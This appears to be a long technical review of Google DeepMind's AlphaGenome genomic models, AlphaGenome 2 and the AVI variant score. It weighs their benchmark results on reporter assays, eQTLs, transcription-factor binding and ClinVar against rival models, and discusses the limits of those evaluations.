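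The data for CAGI5, the fifth Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation, come from saturation mutagenesis experiments by Martin Kircher and colleagues. They cover every one-letter change in selected promoters and enhancers. The CAGI5 organisers split the mutations in each element into a training set and a test set. The miscalibration preprint later reused the same experiments.

| AlphaGenome outputs | Fitted to CAGI5 data? | Average correlation | Comparison |
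|---|---|---|---|
| DNase-seq, matched cell types | No | 0.57 | Level with ChromBPNet and Borzoi |
| DNase-seq, all cell types | Yes | 0.63 | Ahead of Borzoi |
| DNase-seq, RNA-seq and histone marks, all cell types | Yes | 0.65 | Ahead of Borzoi and Enformer |

The fitted versions use LASSO, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights and sets most weights to zero. Its inputs are a mutation's scores on all the chosen tracks. For an element tested in liver cells, the regression might give large weights to two liver tracks, a small one to a kidney track and none to the rest. The penalty is essential because the inputs can outnumber the mutations. AlphaGenome has more than 2,000 tracks of the three types in the last row, but the data for the *TERT* promoter cover only 777 mutations.

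The team fitted a separate regression for each element, using the measured effects of other mutations in the same element. Each regression therefore learns which tracks best reflect that element in that assay, and some of its training mutations may affect the same motifs as the test mutations. The 0.65 is a fair result for the challenge, which provided training data for this purpose, but the unfitted 0.57 is a better guide to AlphaGenome's accuracy on an enhancer that nobody has mutated.

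The team tested Borzoi's ensemble on nearly equal terms with AlphaGenome, using both kinds of regression and the same types of output, so AlphaGenome's lead over Borzoi in the fitted tests is convincing. Enformer's regression drew on less information, because it used DNase-seq and CAGE from all its cell types but not its histone marks. The team describes no regression for ChromBPNet, whose separate models for each cell type don't provide a ready-made set of tracks to combine, so AlphaGenome's lead over ChromBPNet in those tests is not a like-for-like comparison.

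The improvement from 0.57 to 0.63 may come partly from poorly matched cell types in the unfitted test. The models have no track for some of the cells used in the assays, so the team used substitutes, such as adrenal gland for the brain tumour line in the *TERT* assay. A regression that can use every cell type can find a better substitute, or average several tracks to reduce noise.

The team also left *TERT* in the brain tumour line out of the averages, because ChromBPNet's developers had reported results for that gene only in kidney cells. It excluded *MYC* because the regression did not converge for either AlphaGenome or Borzoi, and it excluded the clotting gene *F9* from the DNase-only regressions for the same reason. Nothing suggests that these exclusions favoured AlphaGenome. The *F9* regression did converge when it could use all cell types, and AlphaGenome scored 0.62 to Borzoi's 0.54.

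### Protein binding in a test tube

Another experiment, SNP-SELEX, measures binding without cells. Researchers mix a transcription factor with short pieces of DNA that carry one allele or the other and count how often the protein binds each. Because chromatin and partner proteins are absent, the results depend on the transcription factor and the DNA sequence next to the variant. The public data cover 270 human transcription factors and 95,886 non-coding variants.

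Dutta, Obusan and colleagues (2025) used these data in *DeepVRegulome* to compare their own models with four others. For each transcription factor, they trained a copy of DNABERT, a language model for DNA, to recognise 301-letter sequences from places where the factor binds in cells. They then trained a second set of models on 512-letter sequences. In the comparisons, each factor's score comes from whichever of its two models did better on SNP-SELEX.

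| Outside model | Shared factors | Its mean auROC | DeepVRegulome's mean auROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSEA | 21 | 0.523 | 0.682 |
| Enformer | 46 | 0.666 | 0.646 |
| Borzoi | 61 | 0.679 | 0.638 |
| AlphaGenome | 52 | 0.728 | 0.661 |

AlphaGenome has the highest score and the largest lead over DeepVRegulome, at 0.067 compared with Borzoi's 0.041. Each row covers a different set of factors, so the outside models' leads over DeepVRegulome are a better guide than their raw scores, though still a rough one. Their true leads are probably a little larger, because choosing the better of two DeepVRegulome models after seeing the test results inflates its scores.

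AlphaGenome's lead over DeepVRegulome is smaller for factors with more data. It is 0.067 across factors with at least five variants that change binding, but 0.028 across those with at least 200, and the smaller lead is not statistically significant (p = 0.099). The standard error of one factor's auROC is about 0.13 with five such variants and about 0.02 with 200. This noise makes the results for individual factors unreliable, but it shouldn't consistently favour AlphaGenome. A more likely explanation is that the factors with many such variants have clear motifs, which a small model can learn almost as well as a large one.

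Dutta and colleagues also compared the five models on the 17 factors that all of them could score. They describe AlphaGenome and DeepVRegulome as statistically indistinguishable there, with a p-value of 0.051. This is weak evidence of a tie, because the sample is small and the p-value is very close to the usual cut-off of 0.05.

The DeepVRegulome paper attributes AlphaGenome's advantage to its longer input, which it says helps for some factors, and reports that AlphaGenome did significantly better with its full 1 Mb input than with 16 kb. But the test tube contains only short pieces of DNA, so nothing thousands of letters away can affect the measured binding. AlphaGenome probably does worse on 16 kb because it was trained on 1 Mb inputs, and its accuracy also falls on other tasks when users shorten the input. Results from DeepVRegulome's own models support this explanation, since going from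 301 to 512 letters raised the mean auROC only from 0.611 to 0.626, which could be chance.

DeepVRegulome did best on one measure, the number of cases in which a model correctly predicted which allele a protein prefers. Of 10,513 cases with a clear preference, its 301-letter models got 8,067 right, Borzoi 7,717 and AlphaGenome 7,470. These totals depend heavily on how many proteins each model covers, because a model gets no credit for a protein it can't score. DeepSEA got only 1,939 right, or 18% of all cases, whereas guessing would get 50% of the cases it could score. The totals are useful for choosing a model that covers as many proteins as possible, but they don't show which model predicts direction most accurately.

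### A reporter assay in neurons

*Massively parallel characterization and predictive modelling of neuronal regulatory variation* (Salomon, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest outside test of AlphaGenome on reporter data. The researchers took 270-letter pieces of candidate regulatory DNA from the regions around more than 500 genes, most of them linked to brain or heart disease, and used a virus to insert them into human neurons grown from stem cells. They obtained results for 38,968 single-letter variants, of which 1,018 (2.6%) significantly changed the reporter's activity.

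They then tested how well several models could pick out those 1,018 variants. The models included CADD, a widely used score of how harmful a variant is likely to be, and a ChromBPNet model trained on ATAC-seq data from the same type of neuron. The right-hand columns cover only the 2,711 variants in elements whose activity differed clearly from that of scrambled DNA.

| Model | auROC, all variants | auPRC, all variants | auROC, clear activity | auPRC, clear activity |
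|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.026 | 0.50 | 0.072 |
| CADD | 0.52 | 0.029 | – | – |
| Enformer and AlphaGenome | 0.57–0.58 | About 0.034 | 0.61–0.62 | About 0.10 |
| ChromBPNet, neurons | 0.58 | 0.064 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| AlphaGenome's encoder, trained on the assay | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.43 |

AlphaGenome did barely better than guessing across all the variants and no better than Enformer, a model from 2021. The scoring method probably made its result worse. Salomon and colleagues averaged the size of AlphaGenome's predicted changes over 11 types of output and all cell types, so predictions for splicing in the liver counted alongside those for accessibility in the brain. A reporter assay in neurons can't detect most of those effects. ChromBPNet's score was a single prediction of accessibility in the right cells.

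The AlphaGenome team found that DNase-seq tracks alone worked about as well as ChromBPNet in CAGI5. A better test of AlphaGenome here would therefore use its accessibility tracks from neurons or brain tissue. Keeping the output types separate would also help. *Identifying severe COVID-19 risk variants modulating enhancer reporter activity in lung cells* does this, plotting AlphaGenome's performance on 166 variants separately for each of six output types.

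Salomon and colleagues used Enformer to select most of the rare variants, which complicates the comparison with that model. They took the variants with the largest predicted effects on accessibility, so the rare ones include few with small predicted effects. This makes Enformer's overall score hard to interpret. AlphaGenome's score may be affected too, to the extent that its predictions are similar to Enformer's.

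Accuracy also depended strongly on how active the surrounding DNA was. Among elements with clear activity, the auROC for Enformer and AlphaGenome rose from about 0.55 in the least active quarter to about 0.72 in the most active. This is expected, because breaking a motif can't reduce activity much if there was little to begin with. Only about 7% of the tested elements differed clearly from scrambled DNA, so most variants lay in sequence where the assay had little to detect.

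The last row of the table shows how much further training can help. Salomon and colleagues took AlphaGenome's encoder, the part that condenses the DNA before the transformer, and trained a small network on its output to predict the activity of each piece of DNA. They scored each variant by the difference in predicted activity between its two alleles, using a network that had not been trained on that part of the genome. The auROC rose to 0.78. The auPRC rose to 0.27, about ten times the value expected from guessing.

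The encoder evidently captures a lot about reporter activity that is missing from AlphaGenome's averaged scores. A fitted head also improved AlphaGenome's splicing predictions on OpenSplice, though by much less. But the new network was trained on the same assay in the same cells, which gave it a large advantage over every other model in the table. Salomon and colleagues point out that the models differ in both training data and cell types, so the comparison can't show which matters more. Training the same network on Enformer's internal values, or from scratch, would show how much of the 0.78 is due to AlphaGenome.

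### Reporter activity and the natural genome

A model could predict the effects of variants in the genome perfectly and still do badly on a reporter assay, because distant enhancers and the natural chromatin don't affect the assay's result. A piece of DNA that is normally tightly packed in neurons may become active in the reporter. A mutation in that piece can change the reporter's activity even if it would have no effect at its normal place in a neuron's genome.

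The neuronal data suggest that this happens often. About two-thirds of the elements with clear activity had no record of being active in brain tissue, though the records are incomplete. ChromBPNet did best on the 453 variants in chromatin open in these neurons, with an auROC of 0.75 and an auPRC of 0.40. Only 38 of those variants had significant effects, so both figures are uncertain.

Reporter assays and population studies also tend to identify different variants. The 1,018 variants that changed reporter activity were no more likely than the others to be fine-mapped brain eQTLs or to overlap known disease associations. Some of this mismatch arises because the study sampled DNA around chosen genes instead of disease associations, and because eQTL studies miss weak effects. Still, the mismatch means that neither kind of data can be the final standard for a model.

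The caQTL results are therefore better evidence of how AlphaGenome will perform on a variant in its natural place in the genome. The reporter results are more relevant to designing short pieces of regulatory DNA, for example to switch on a gene therapy in one type of cell. Anyone doing this would do well to fit the model to reporter data from those cells before relying on its predictions.

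## Whether the scores distinguish cell types

A variant's effect can depend on the cell type, so a useful score has to differ between cell types when the real effect does. None of the variant tests that Avsec and colleagues describe measures this directly. The neuronal reporter assay study averaged AlphaGenome's predictions over all cell types, which probably made them less accurate. AlphaGenome 2, released in November 2026, is largely an attempt to improve how well the scores distinguish cell types.

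### Why a variant can matter in only one cell type

A variant that breaks a transcription factor's binding motif should matter only in cells that contain that factor. For example, breaking a GATA1 motif might lower a gene's expression in developing red blood cells, which need GATA1, but have no effect in a neuron without it.

The usual bulk measurements can hide such effects because they pool the RNA from a whole piece of tissue, which contains many types of cell. If all the cells normally express a gene equally, and a variant doubles its expression in an immune cell type that makes up 5% of the tissue, the total rises by only 5%. An eQTL study of that tissue could easily miss the variant. Single-cell sequencing measures each cell separately, so researchers can sort the cells by type before comparing people.

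### How a high correlation can hide the problem

A model can look accurate in every tissue without telling any of them apart. In this made-up example, it predicts the same expression in liver and brain for each of three genes:

| Gene | Measured in liver | Measured in brain | Predicted in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The correlation between predicted and measured expression is high (0.99 in liver and 0.97 in brain) because the model correctly predicts which genes are generally active. But it doesn't predict that gene A is more active in liver, or that genes B and C are more active in brain.

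Subtracting each gene's mean across tissues before calculating the correlation fixes this problem. In liver, the measured values become +1, −1 and −1, while the predictions all become zero, so the model's apparent accuracy disappears.

Tests of variants have the same problem. Avsec and colleagues used AlphaGenome's score for the matching tissue when they tested it on the GTEx eQTLs. But many eQTLs have similar effects in several tissues, so a model that gave each variant the same score in every tissue could still do well.

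### What the Nature paper measured and conceded

Avsec and colleagues did test whether the track predictions distinguish tissues. They put the expression values from all tracks on a common scale, then checked how well AlphaGenome predicted which genes are unusually active in a given tissue and in which tissues a given gene is unusually active.

AlphaGenome predicted cell-type-specific differences in expression 14.7% better than Borzoi in relative terms. For example, if Borzoi's correlation were 0.50, AlphaGenome's would be about 0.57. This is a clear lead, but both models could still be inaccurate.

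The results for contact maps are similar. AlphaGenome beat Orca, a specialist model of how the genome folds, by 6.3% at predicting the maps and by 42.3% at predicting how they differ between cell types. These are relative improvements, so some of the larger lead could reflect a low score for Orca, since even a small gain over a low score is a large percentage.

These results concern the reference genome, and a model could learn that a gene's activity is specific to the liver without learning which DNA letters cause this. Avsec and colleagues acknowledge that reproducing tissue-specific expression patterns and "predicting condition-specific variant effects" remain challenging. They also want better predictions of how splicing varies between tissues. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to paper on Google DeepMind’s AlphaGenome*, Kristian Helin, who heads the Institute of Cancer Research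 in London, also called cell-type-specific regulation an important challenge.

The paper gives one encouraging example, involving mutations that cause a leukaemia of T cells by switching on the gene *TAL1*. AlphaGenome predicted that these mutations would raise the gene's expression more than shuffled control mutations would, and the gap was widest in relevant tissues such as the thymus and blood-forming cells. This is the pattern we would expect if the scores distinguish cell types to some extent, but the example covers only one gene. AlphaGenome also has no track for the cell in which this leukaemia starts, so the team had to use the closest match, a precursor of other blood cells.

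### An outside test on two cell lines

Bjerregaard and colleagues, the Copenhagen group behind the OpenSplice comparison, tested more directly whether models can predict how a mutation's effect differs between cell types. They used an experiment that had measured the same mutations in HepG2, a liver cancer line, and K562, the leukaemia line used in the CRISPRi tests. For each of 128 regulatory elements, they calculated how well a model predicted a mutation's average effect across the two lines, and how well it predicted the difference in effect between them.

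They also ran a test without variants. They checked whether each model's predicted expression of 5,782 genes in a GTEx tissue identified that tissue out of 51.

| Model | Average effect (correlation) | Difference between lines (correlation) | Tissues identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGenome, own outputs | 0.532 | 0.398 | 68.6% |
| NTv3 (650 million parameters), fitted head | 0.492 | 0.256 | 56.9% |
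| Enformer | – | 0.282 | 31.4% |
| Regression on counts of short DNA sequences | – | 0.211 | 7.8% |
| Guessing | 0 | 0 | 2.0% |

AlphaGenome beat the other models on both measures of specificity without any fitting to the mutation data. However, it was clearly worse at predicting the difference between the two cell lines than at predicting the average effect. NTv3 came close to AlphaGenome on the average but fell well behind on the difference, so a benchmark that tested only the average effect would have made the two models look much more similar than they are.

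Measurement noise probably explains part of the gap between 0.532 and 0.398. When a mutation has roughly the same effect in both cell lines, subtracting one effect from the other removes most of the real signal and leaves the noise. But liver and blood cells are very different, and two kinds of T cell, which share most of their transcription factors, should be harder to tell apart.

AlphaGenome identified 35 of the 51 tissues (68.6%), which is good but well below the 99% identified using measured profiles from a separate group of donors. Because AlphaGenome's training data include GTEx, the student model had already been trained on measurements of these genes. If Bjerregaard and colleagues used that model, the 68.6% might overstate its accuracy.

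AlphaGenome did better when expression differed widely between tissues. For each gene and tissue, the group picked the other tissue where the gene's measured expression differed most, then compared the predicted and measured differences. The correlation was 0.775 for AlphaGenome and 0.594 for NTv3. This test leaves out the small differences between related tissues, which are the hardest to predict.

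### How AlphaGenome 2 uses the cell type

Part of the difficulty comes from AlphaGenome's design. It uses the same internal values for every tissue, and only the last step, a weighted sum of those values, differs between tracks. The shared values therefore have to contain everything that distinguishes a liver cell from a neuron, in a form that a weighted sum can pick out.

AlphaGenome 2 instead takes the cell type as an input. The user supplies a megabase of DNA, the species and a condition, which can be a tissue, cell line, cell type or cell state (such as an activated immune cell). According to Gayoso and colleagues, the model represents the condition as an embedding, a list of numbers that adjusts its internal values from the earliest layers onwards. The layers that do this use adaptive normalisation, which typically has this form:

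adjusted value = scale × normalised value + shift

The scale and the shift depend on the condition. For example, one internal value might be high wherever a GATA1 motif appears. The model could double that value for developing red blood cells and multiply it by zero for neurons. Later layers would then use the motif to predict which enhancers are active in red blood cells and ignore it in neurons. If the model received the condition only at the end, it would already have combined the motif with the surrounding sequence.

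This probably makes AlphaGenome 2 slower for comparing many cell types. The original model predicts every track in one run per allele. If the condition changes the calculation from the start, comparing 28 cell types takes 28 runs per allele.

Earlier models had also used conditioning or trained on single-cell data. Gayoso and colleagues say that neither approach alone had substantially improved on models such as Borzoi and AlphaGenome in cell-type specificity or variant effect prediction. They attribute AlphaGenome 2's gains to the combination of early conditioning and a larger, more varied training set.

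### Training on single cells

The original AlphaGenome was trained only on bulk data. AlphaGenome 2 adds 3,977 tracks of single-cell RNA-seq and ATAC-seq from 36 human and mouse studies. Most single cells yield too little data for a good track, so researchers combine the measurements from all the cells of one type into a "pseudobulk" track. The new data also include DNA methylation, a chemical mark on the DNA, for 185 human tissues and cell types.

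Training has four stages:

- In pretraining, eight models learn to predict the measured tracks under each condition.
- In condition refinement, the team freezes most of each model and improves only the embeddings and the layers that use them.
- In distillation, one student learns from the eight models on randomly mutated DNA, as in the original AlphaGenome, but its targets are their average predictions instead of a single teacher's.
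- In post-training, the team freezes the student and trains an encoder that turns a cell's RNA measurements into an embedding the student can use. The cells come from a collection of 107 million human single-cell profiles.

The encoder lets researchers study cell states that have no track in the training data. A laboratory can measure RNA in its own cells, use the encoder to turn the measurements into a condition, and score variants without retraining the model. According to *AlphaGenome 2 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of the release, each request can include up to 256 cells. In the *TAL1* example, a researcher with RNA data from the right kind of developing T cell could use those data instead of substituting another blood cell.

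AlphaGenome 2 can also fill in missing measurements. It treats the condition, such as the cell type, separately from the type of output, so it can predict histone marks in a rare cell type where laboratories have measured only RNA. These predictions are useful because nobody has the data, which also makes them hard to check.

### The TenK10K test

The main test of variant effects uses TenK10K, a study with enough donors to find eQTLs in individual types of immune cell. *AI能从DNA锁定致病细胞了！谷歌AlphaGenome 2帮助糖尿病癌症寻找新药靶点* (文婷, 2026), a Chinese news article about the release, reports that the evaluation covers 28 of these cell types. The model must identify the causal eQTLs, and it is scored by recall at 90% precision, which is the share of causal variants it finds when 90% of its selections are correct.

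AlphaGenome 2 found 30%. The original model found 16%, even after the team had fine-tuned it on single-cell data.

This comparison is fairly demanding because the team fine-tuned the original AlphaGenome on single-cell data. Without fine-tuning, AlphaGenome 2 might have won simply because only it had trained on such data. AlphaGenome 2 may still have benefited from training on more single-cell data. Gayoso and colleagues report that it also beat two specialised single-cell models, even when those models had trained directly on the data in question and AlphaGenome 2 had not.

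At 30% recall, AlphaGenome 2 would still miss about 700 of 1,000 causal variants. It would find the other 300, along with 33 false positives. The fine-tuned original would miss 840.

The 90% precision may not hold in everyday use, because it depends on how many harmless variants there are for each causal one. If the test had one harmless control for every causal variant, the 33 false positives would be about 3.3% of the controls. At that rate, a researcher searching DNA with 20 harmless variants for every causal one would get about 667 false positives for the same 300 correct ones, and precision would fall to 31%.

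The rise in recall may not come entirely from better cell-type specificity. A variant that acts in every immune cell would count as an eQTL in all 28 types, and a model could find it without telling those types apart. Variants that act in only a few types are a more direct test of specificity.

文婷 also reports an improvement from 23% to 43% in predicting whether a variant raises or lowers expression. These percentages can't be ordinary accuracy, because guessing would get about 50%. They may be the share of eQTLs that each model covers at a fixed level of accuracy, as with the original AlphaGenome's 41% on the GTEx data. The increase is large either way, but it is hard to tell how reliable the predicted directions are without knowing the measure.

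TenK10K covers only immune cells, which researchers can collect from many living people. Gayoso and colleagues point out that large single-cell eQTL studies are still limited to a few accessible tissues. This kind of test is therefore least able to check predictions for cells such as neurons or heart muscle, where AlphaGenome 2 would be most useful.

### Enhancers and a variant near *ETS2*

Enhancers vary between cell types even more than genes do, so linking them to genes is another test of whether the scores distinguish cell types. Gayoso and colleagues report that AlphaGenome 2 achieved the best result yet on this task, and beat both the fine-tuned original and the specialised single-cell models on distant enhancers. They used it to predict enhancer–gene links in hundreds of human cell types and to score nearly 7 million variants, most of them common in the population or associated with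 traits.

In research on inflammatory bowel disease, James Lee's group spent a year and a half on experiments showing that a variant far from any gene makes *ETS2* overactive in immune cells of the gut. Google DeepMind gave seven candidate variants from the same region to AlphaGenome 2. According to 文婷, the model picked the right variant, gene and kind of immune cell in about half an hour.

People want the model to answer this kind of question, and getting all three parts right is more impressive than picking the right variant out of seven, which would happen by chance 14% of the time. But the answer was already known, and Google DeepMind chose the example. The evidence would be much stronger if the team published predictions for a few dozen unsolved regions before anyone did the experiments.

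### No outside tests yet

All the AlphaGenome 2 results here come from Google DeepMind, which built the model. By early December 2026, no outside group appeared to have published a test of it. Bjerregaard and colleagues' benchmark came out in the same month as AlphaGenome 2 but tested the original AlphaGenome.

Outside researchers can now begin to check the claims, because *AlphaGenome 2 출시* describes free online access for non-commercial research. The code and weights are due only after formal publication. Until then, other groups can score variants, but they can't retrain the model with either the early conditioning or the single-cell data removed to see which matters more.

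AlphaGenome 2 also appears to have no published result on the original 26 variant tests, so the count of 25 out of 26 applies only to the first model. AlphaGenome 2 may well do better on the eQTL tests, but its gains in immune cells don't indicate whether it would now beat Pangolin on MFASS, where cell type matters little.

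## Disease variants and individual genomes

AlphaGenome predicts only molecular measurements, such as how much RNA a cell makes. Even a perfect prediction of a variant's effect on every gene in every cell type would not show whether the variant causes disease, because that also depends on what the affected genes do, how much of their proteins the body needs and, often, the person's other genes and environment.

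### From a molecular effect to a disease

A sequence-to-function model can correctly predict how a variant changes gene expression without helping a doctor decide whether the variant matters. Suppose one variant switches off one of a person's two copies of gene A, and another does the same to gene B in someone else. Each person has about half the usual RNA from the affected gene. Half is enough for many genes, so the first person may be healthy, but the second becomes ill if half is too little for gene B. A good model should still give both variants the same score.

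The *APOL4* variant has a large predicted effect, but many people carry it. A variant can also cause disease despite a small score. It might change expression by a few per cent in a gene where that matters, or act only during a few days of embryonic development for which AlphaGenome has no track.

In a Mendelian disease, variants in a single gene are enough to cause illness, so their molecular effects are often large. A complex trait, such as height or the risk of diabetes, depends on thousands of variants that each contribute a little. Avsec and colleagues say AlphaGenome is of limited use for complex traits because these also depend on development, environment and what each gene does.

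### Candidate disease variants against controls

The team nevertheless checked whether non-coding variants that affect traits tend to get high scores. They used 338 candidate causal variants for Mendelian traits and 1,140 for complex traits, each with nine matched controls. The variants come from TraitGym, a benchmark that Gonzalo Benegas and colleagues released in 2025.

The team counted the variants whose quantile scores passed each of several thresholds in at least one track. At stricter thresholds, candidates became many times more likely than controls to pass. But few candidates passed those thresholds, and the share that did was especially low for the complex-trait variants.

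To illustrate this combination with hypothetical numbers, suppose 20% of the Mendelian candidates and 2% of their controls pass a threshold. The enrichment is tenfold, and about 129 variants pass, of which 68 are candidates. The other 270 candidates go undetected. In a patient with one causal variant among 1,000, the same threshold would flag about 20 harmless variants and have a one-in-five chance of flagging the causal one.

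The threshold is also more lenient than it looks, because a variant has to pass it in only one track. If 1% of common variants exceed a cut-off on any given track, far more than 1% will exceed it on at least one of several thousand tracks. The enrichment is still a fair comparison because the controls are scored on the same number of tracks, but a single extreme track is weaker evidence about a variant than the 1% figure suggests.

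Low recall has several likely causes. AlphaGenome underestimates the effects of distant enhancers and lacks many cell types. The complex-trait variants are also only candidates, so some probably do nothing. Some false positives may be correct molecular predictions, because a control variant that does raise a gene's expression still counts as a false positive here if the change doesn't affect the trait.

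The scores can suggest a mechanism. The team sorted the variants that passed into those with predicted effects on local chromatin only, on expression only, or on both. For several Mendelian variants, they could trace the predicted effects from a broken motif to lower chromatin accessibility and then to lower expression. This is useful for planning experiments, even if the score is a poor way to find the variant.

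### The *TAL1* mutations

The paper's main case study is a T-cell leukaemia in which non-coding mutations switch on *TAL1*. Some create a new enhancer upstream of the gene, others create one downstream, and one is a single-letter change in an intron.

Avsec and colleagues examined a small insertion 7.5 kb from *TAL1*. AlphaGenome predicted that the mutation would increase two histone marks typical of active enhancers at the insertion site, reduce two repressive marks near the start of *TAL1*, and increase a mark of active transcription along the gene. It also predicted more *TAL1* RNA. These predictions are consistent with each other, and the new enhancer matches earlier laboratory observations.

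In silico mutagenesis then suggested a cause. In the normal sequence, no single change within 40 letters of the site affected the predicted expression of *TAL1*. With the insertion, the letters that affected the prediction formed a motif for the transcription factor MYB, matching the mechanism that Mansour and colleagues reported in 2014. The prediction also depended on a second motif nearby, similar to those that ETS-family proteins bind. Its function is unknown, so deleting it in leukaemia cells would test the model.

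This is a good demonstration of how the outputs work together, but it isn't a benchmark. The team chose a gene whose mechanism was already known, and every mutation raises its expression, so a model that always predicted an increase would get every direction right. For the insertions, the controls were random insertions of the same length at the same place. Beating these controls shows that the inserted letters affect the prediction, but not that AlphaGenome could find the insertion among the thousands of other mutations in a tumour, which is what a cancer researcher needs to do.

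### Judging harm from evolution

Another group of methods uses evidence from evolution. Conservation scores compare the same stretch of DNA across many species. If a letter has stayed the same in hundreds of mammals while its neighbours changed, natural selection has probably removed changes there, so a new change is likely to be harmful. CADD, the harm score that Salomon and colleagues included in their neuronal test, combines conservation with many other annotations.

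DNA language models learn similar patterns by predicting missing or upcoming letters, without any laboratory measurements. GPN-MSA makes its predictions from an alignment, in which the matching DNA of many species is lined up letter by letter. Evo 2 takes a single sequence, but its developers trained it on the genomes of viruses, bacteria, plants and animals. The usual score for a variant is:

language-model score = log(probability of the alternative letter) − log(probability of the reference letter)

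If a model gives the reference base A a probability of 0.90 and the alternative C a probability of 0.01, the score is ln(0.01/0.90), or about −4.5. A strongly negative score means the change would be unusual at that position, which is often a sign that it is harmful.

Evolution-based methods cover the step that AlphaGenome leaves out, from molecular effects to health, because selection acts on the health of the whole organism. But they don't identify the affected tissue or gene, or the direction of the effect. They should also be weaker on diseases of old age, which selection acts on only weakly, and on regulatory DNA that evolved recently. Avsec and colleagues call AlphaGenome a useful complement to conservation measures, which seems right.

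For the 26 variant tests, the summary chart in Avsec and colleagues' preprint compares AlphaGenome only with Pangolin, DeltaSplice, AbSplice, Borzoi and ChromBPNet, not with CADD, GPN-MSA or conservation scores. That is reasonable for most of the tests. A conservation score doesn't show the direction of an effect and is the same in every tissue, so it can't predict whether a variant raises expression in the liver. But the ClinVar splicing tests and the causality tasks only require a model to rank variants, so CADD or GPN-MSA could have been included. AlphaGenome's result of 25 out of 26 is therefore no evidence that it finds disease variants better than these methods do.

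TraitGym gives some reason to doubt that it would. Benegas and colleagues found that CADD and GPN-MSA did well on Mendelian traits and complex diseases, while Enformer and Borzoi did better on complex traits that aren't diseases. Evo 2 improved with size but still trailed alignment-based methods, particularly on variants in enhancers. That comparison predates AlphaGenome. AlphaGenome is clearly better than Borzoi at predicting the direction of an effect, but finding causal variants doesn't depend on direction, and the two models performed about equally well on causal eQTLs.

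Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) report a similar ranking on ClinVar in *GENERator*. Their 3-billion-parameter language model performed about as well as a 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, but GPN-MSA and CADD outperformed both. Models that need no alignment are easier to use on species with few sequenced relatives, but for human variants, the alignment evidently still contains information that these models haven't learned from single sequences.

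The ranking of AlphaGenome and CADD can reverse when the test measures a molecular effect. In Salomon and colleagues' neuronal reporter assay, AlphaGenome did slightly better than CADD, though both predicted the results poorly.

### AlphaGenome Atlas and the AVI score

In September 2026 Google DeepMind released the AlphaGenome Atlas, a resource that combines both kinds of evidence. It contains precomputed AlphaGenome predictions for all 9 billion possible single-letter changes to the human genome, three for each of about 3 billion letters (Google DeepMind, *AlphaGenome Atlas*, 2026). According to Switzerland Omics (2026), a geneticist's reading of the accompanying preprint, the Atlas also covers more than 100 million observed insertions and deletions and holds about 27,000 numbers for an average variant.

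Few people want 27,000 numbers, so the team also trained a separate model to produce a single one, the AlphaGenome Variant Impact (AVI) score. It has 18 inputs:

| Inputs | Number | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGenome features | 10 | Predicted effects on accessibility, binding, expression, splicing and other modalities |
| AlphaMissense | 1 | Likely damage from changing an amino acid |
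| Protein-disruption flags | 3 | A lost start, a lost stop, or a premature stop or frameshift |
| Conservation scores | 2 | How little the position has changed across species |
| Indel flags | 2 | Whether the variant is an insertion or a deletion |

AVI is a weighted sum with an unusual feature. One set of weights is the same for every variant. A small neural network produces a second set for each variant from its own inputs, so a strong splicing prediction can count for more in one variant than in another. Leaving out the constants and the adjustment for indels:

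raw AVI = sum over features of (shared weight + variant-specific weight) × feature value

Suppose a variant has a splicing feature of 2 and a conservation feature of 0.5. If the shared weights are 0.3 and 0.4 and the variant-specific weights are 0.5 and 0.1, the combined weights are 0.8 for splicing and 0.5 for conservation. The raw score is then 0.8 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.85, most of which comes from splicing. The released score is an average over six such models.

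The team trained AVI on variants from gnomAD without using clinical labels. They labelled variants with a frequency below 0.1% as "proxy impactful" and more common ones as "proxy neutral". They also balanced the two groups by type of letter change and neighbouring letters, so that AVI couldn't distinguish the groups just by learning which sequences mutate most often.

These labels are very noisy. Most rare variants are rare because they arose recently, not because they do harm. The method can still work because harmful variants make up a larger share of the rare group, and a model trained on enough examples will learn the difference. But a high AVI score means a variant resembles those that stay rare, which doesn't establish that it causes a particular disease.

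Users normally see AVI as a rank on a logarithmic scale:

scaled AVI = −10 × log₁₀(share of single-letter variants that score at least as high)

A score of 10 puts a variant in the top 10% of the 9 billion possible variants, a score of 20 in the top 1% (about 90 million variants), and a score of 30 in the top 0.1% (about 9 million). Switzerland Omics stresses that a score of 20 does not mean a variant has a 99% chance of causing disease.

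Raw and scaled AVI scores are easy to mix up. *Unlocking the Regulatory Genome by ARGUS* (Dutta, Obusan and colleagues, 2026) gives the cancer-risk variant rs6983267 an AVI of 0.570 and describes this as high. A scaled score of 0.570 would rank the variant below about 88% of all variants, so the figure is presumably the raw score.

### How AVI performed

Google DeepMind describes AVI as best in class on many benchmarks. Agentpedia's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026), an online guide to the release, gives these auPRCs for separating harmful from harmless ClinVar variants. GPN-Star is another family of evolution-based models.

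| ClinVar variants | AVI | Next best or better | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intronic | 0.76 | 0.44 | GPN-Star-V |
| Synonymous | 0.57 | 0.35 | CADD |
| 3′ untranslated region | 0.50 | 0.18 | GPN-Star-M |
| Protein-altering | 0.90 | 0.86 | GPN-Star-V |
| 5′ untranslated region | 0.26 | 0.27 | GPN-Star-V |

AlphaGenome's leads over evolution-based models are very large on intronic and synonymous variants. Both groups contain many variants that cause disease through splicing, which AlphaGenome predicts directly and evolution-based models have to infer. The gap to a specialized splicing model would be smaller, since Pangolin came within 0.02 of AlphaGenome on a similar group of ClinVar variants.

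AVI does no better than GPN-Star on variants in the 5′ untranslated region, the stretch of RNA before the protein code begins. These variants can change how efficiently the cell makes protein from the RNA, which AlphaGenome does not predict. This plausibly explains the result, though the low scores of both models suggest that variants in this region are difficult to predict in general.

Tests on ClinVar may make AVI look more accurate than it is. Laboratories treat a high frequency in the population as evidence that a variant is harmless, and AVI learned to separate common variants from rare ones. Some of its success could therefore come from recognising variants that laboratories called benign because they are common. Switzerland Omics raises the same general concern about overlapping evidence. Testing AVI on harmful variants and equally rare harmless ones would largely remove the problem.

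Experiments avoid this circularity. In saturation genome editing, researchers make every possible one-letter change to part of a gene in living cells and measure the effects. AVI had the highest correlation with the measured effects in eight of ten such screens. These screens usually target protein-coding exons and their edges, so AlphaMissense and the protein-disruption flags may account for much of this result.

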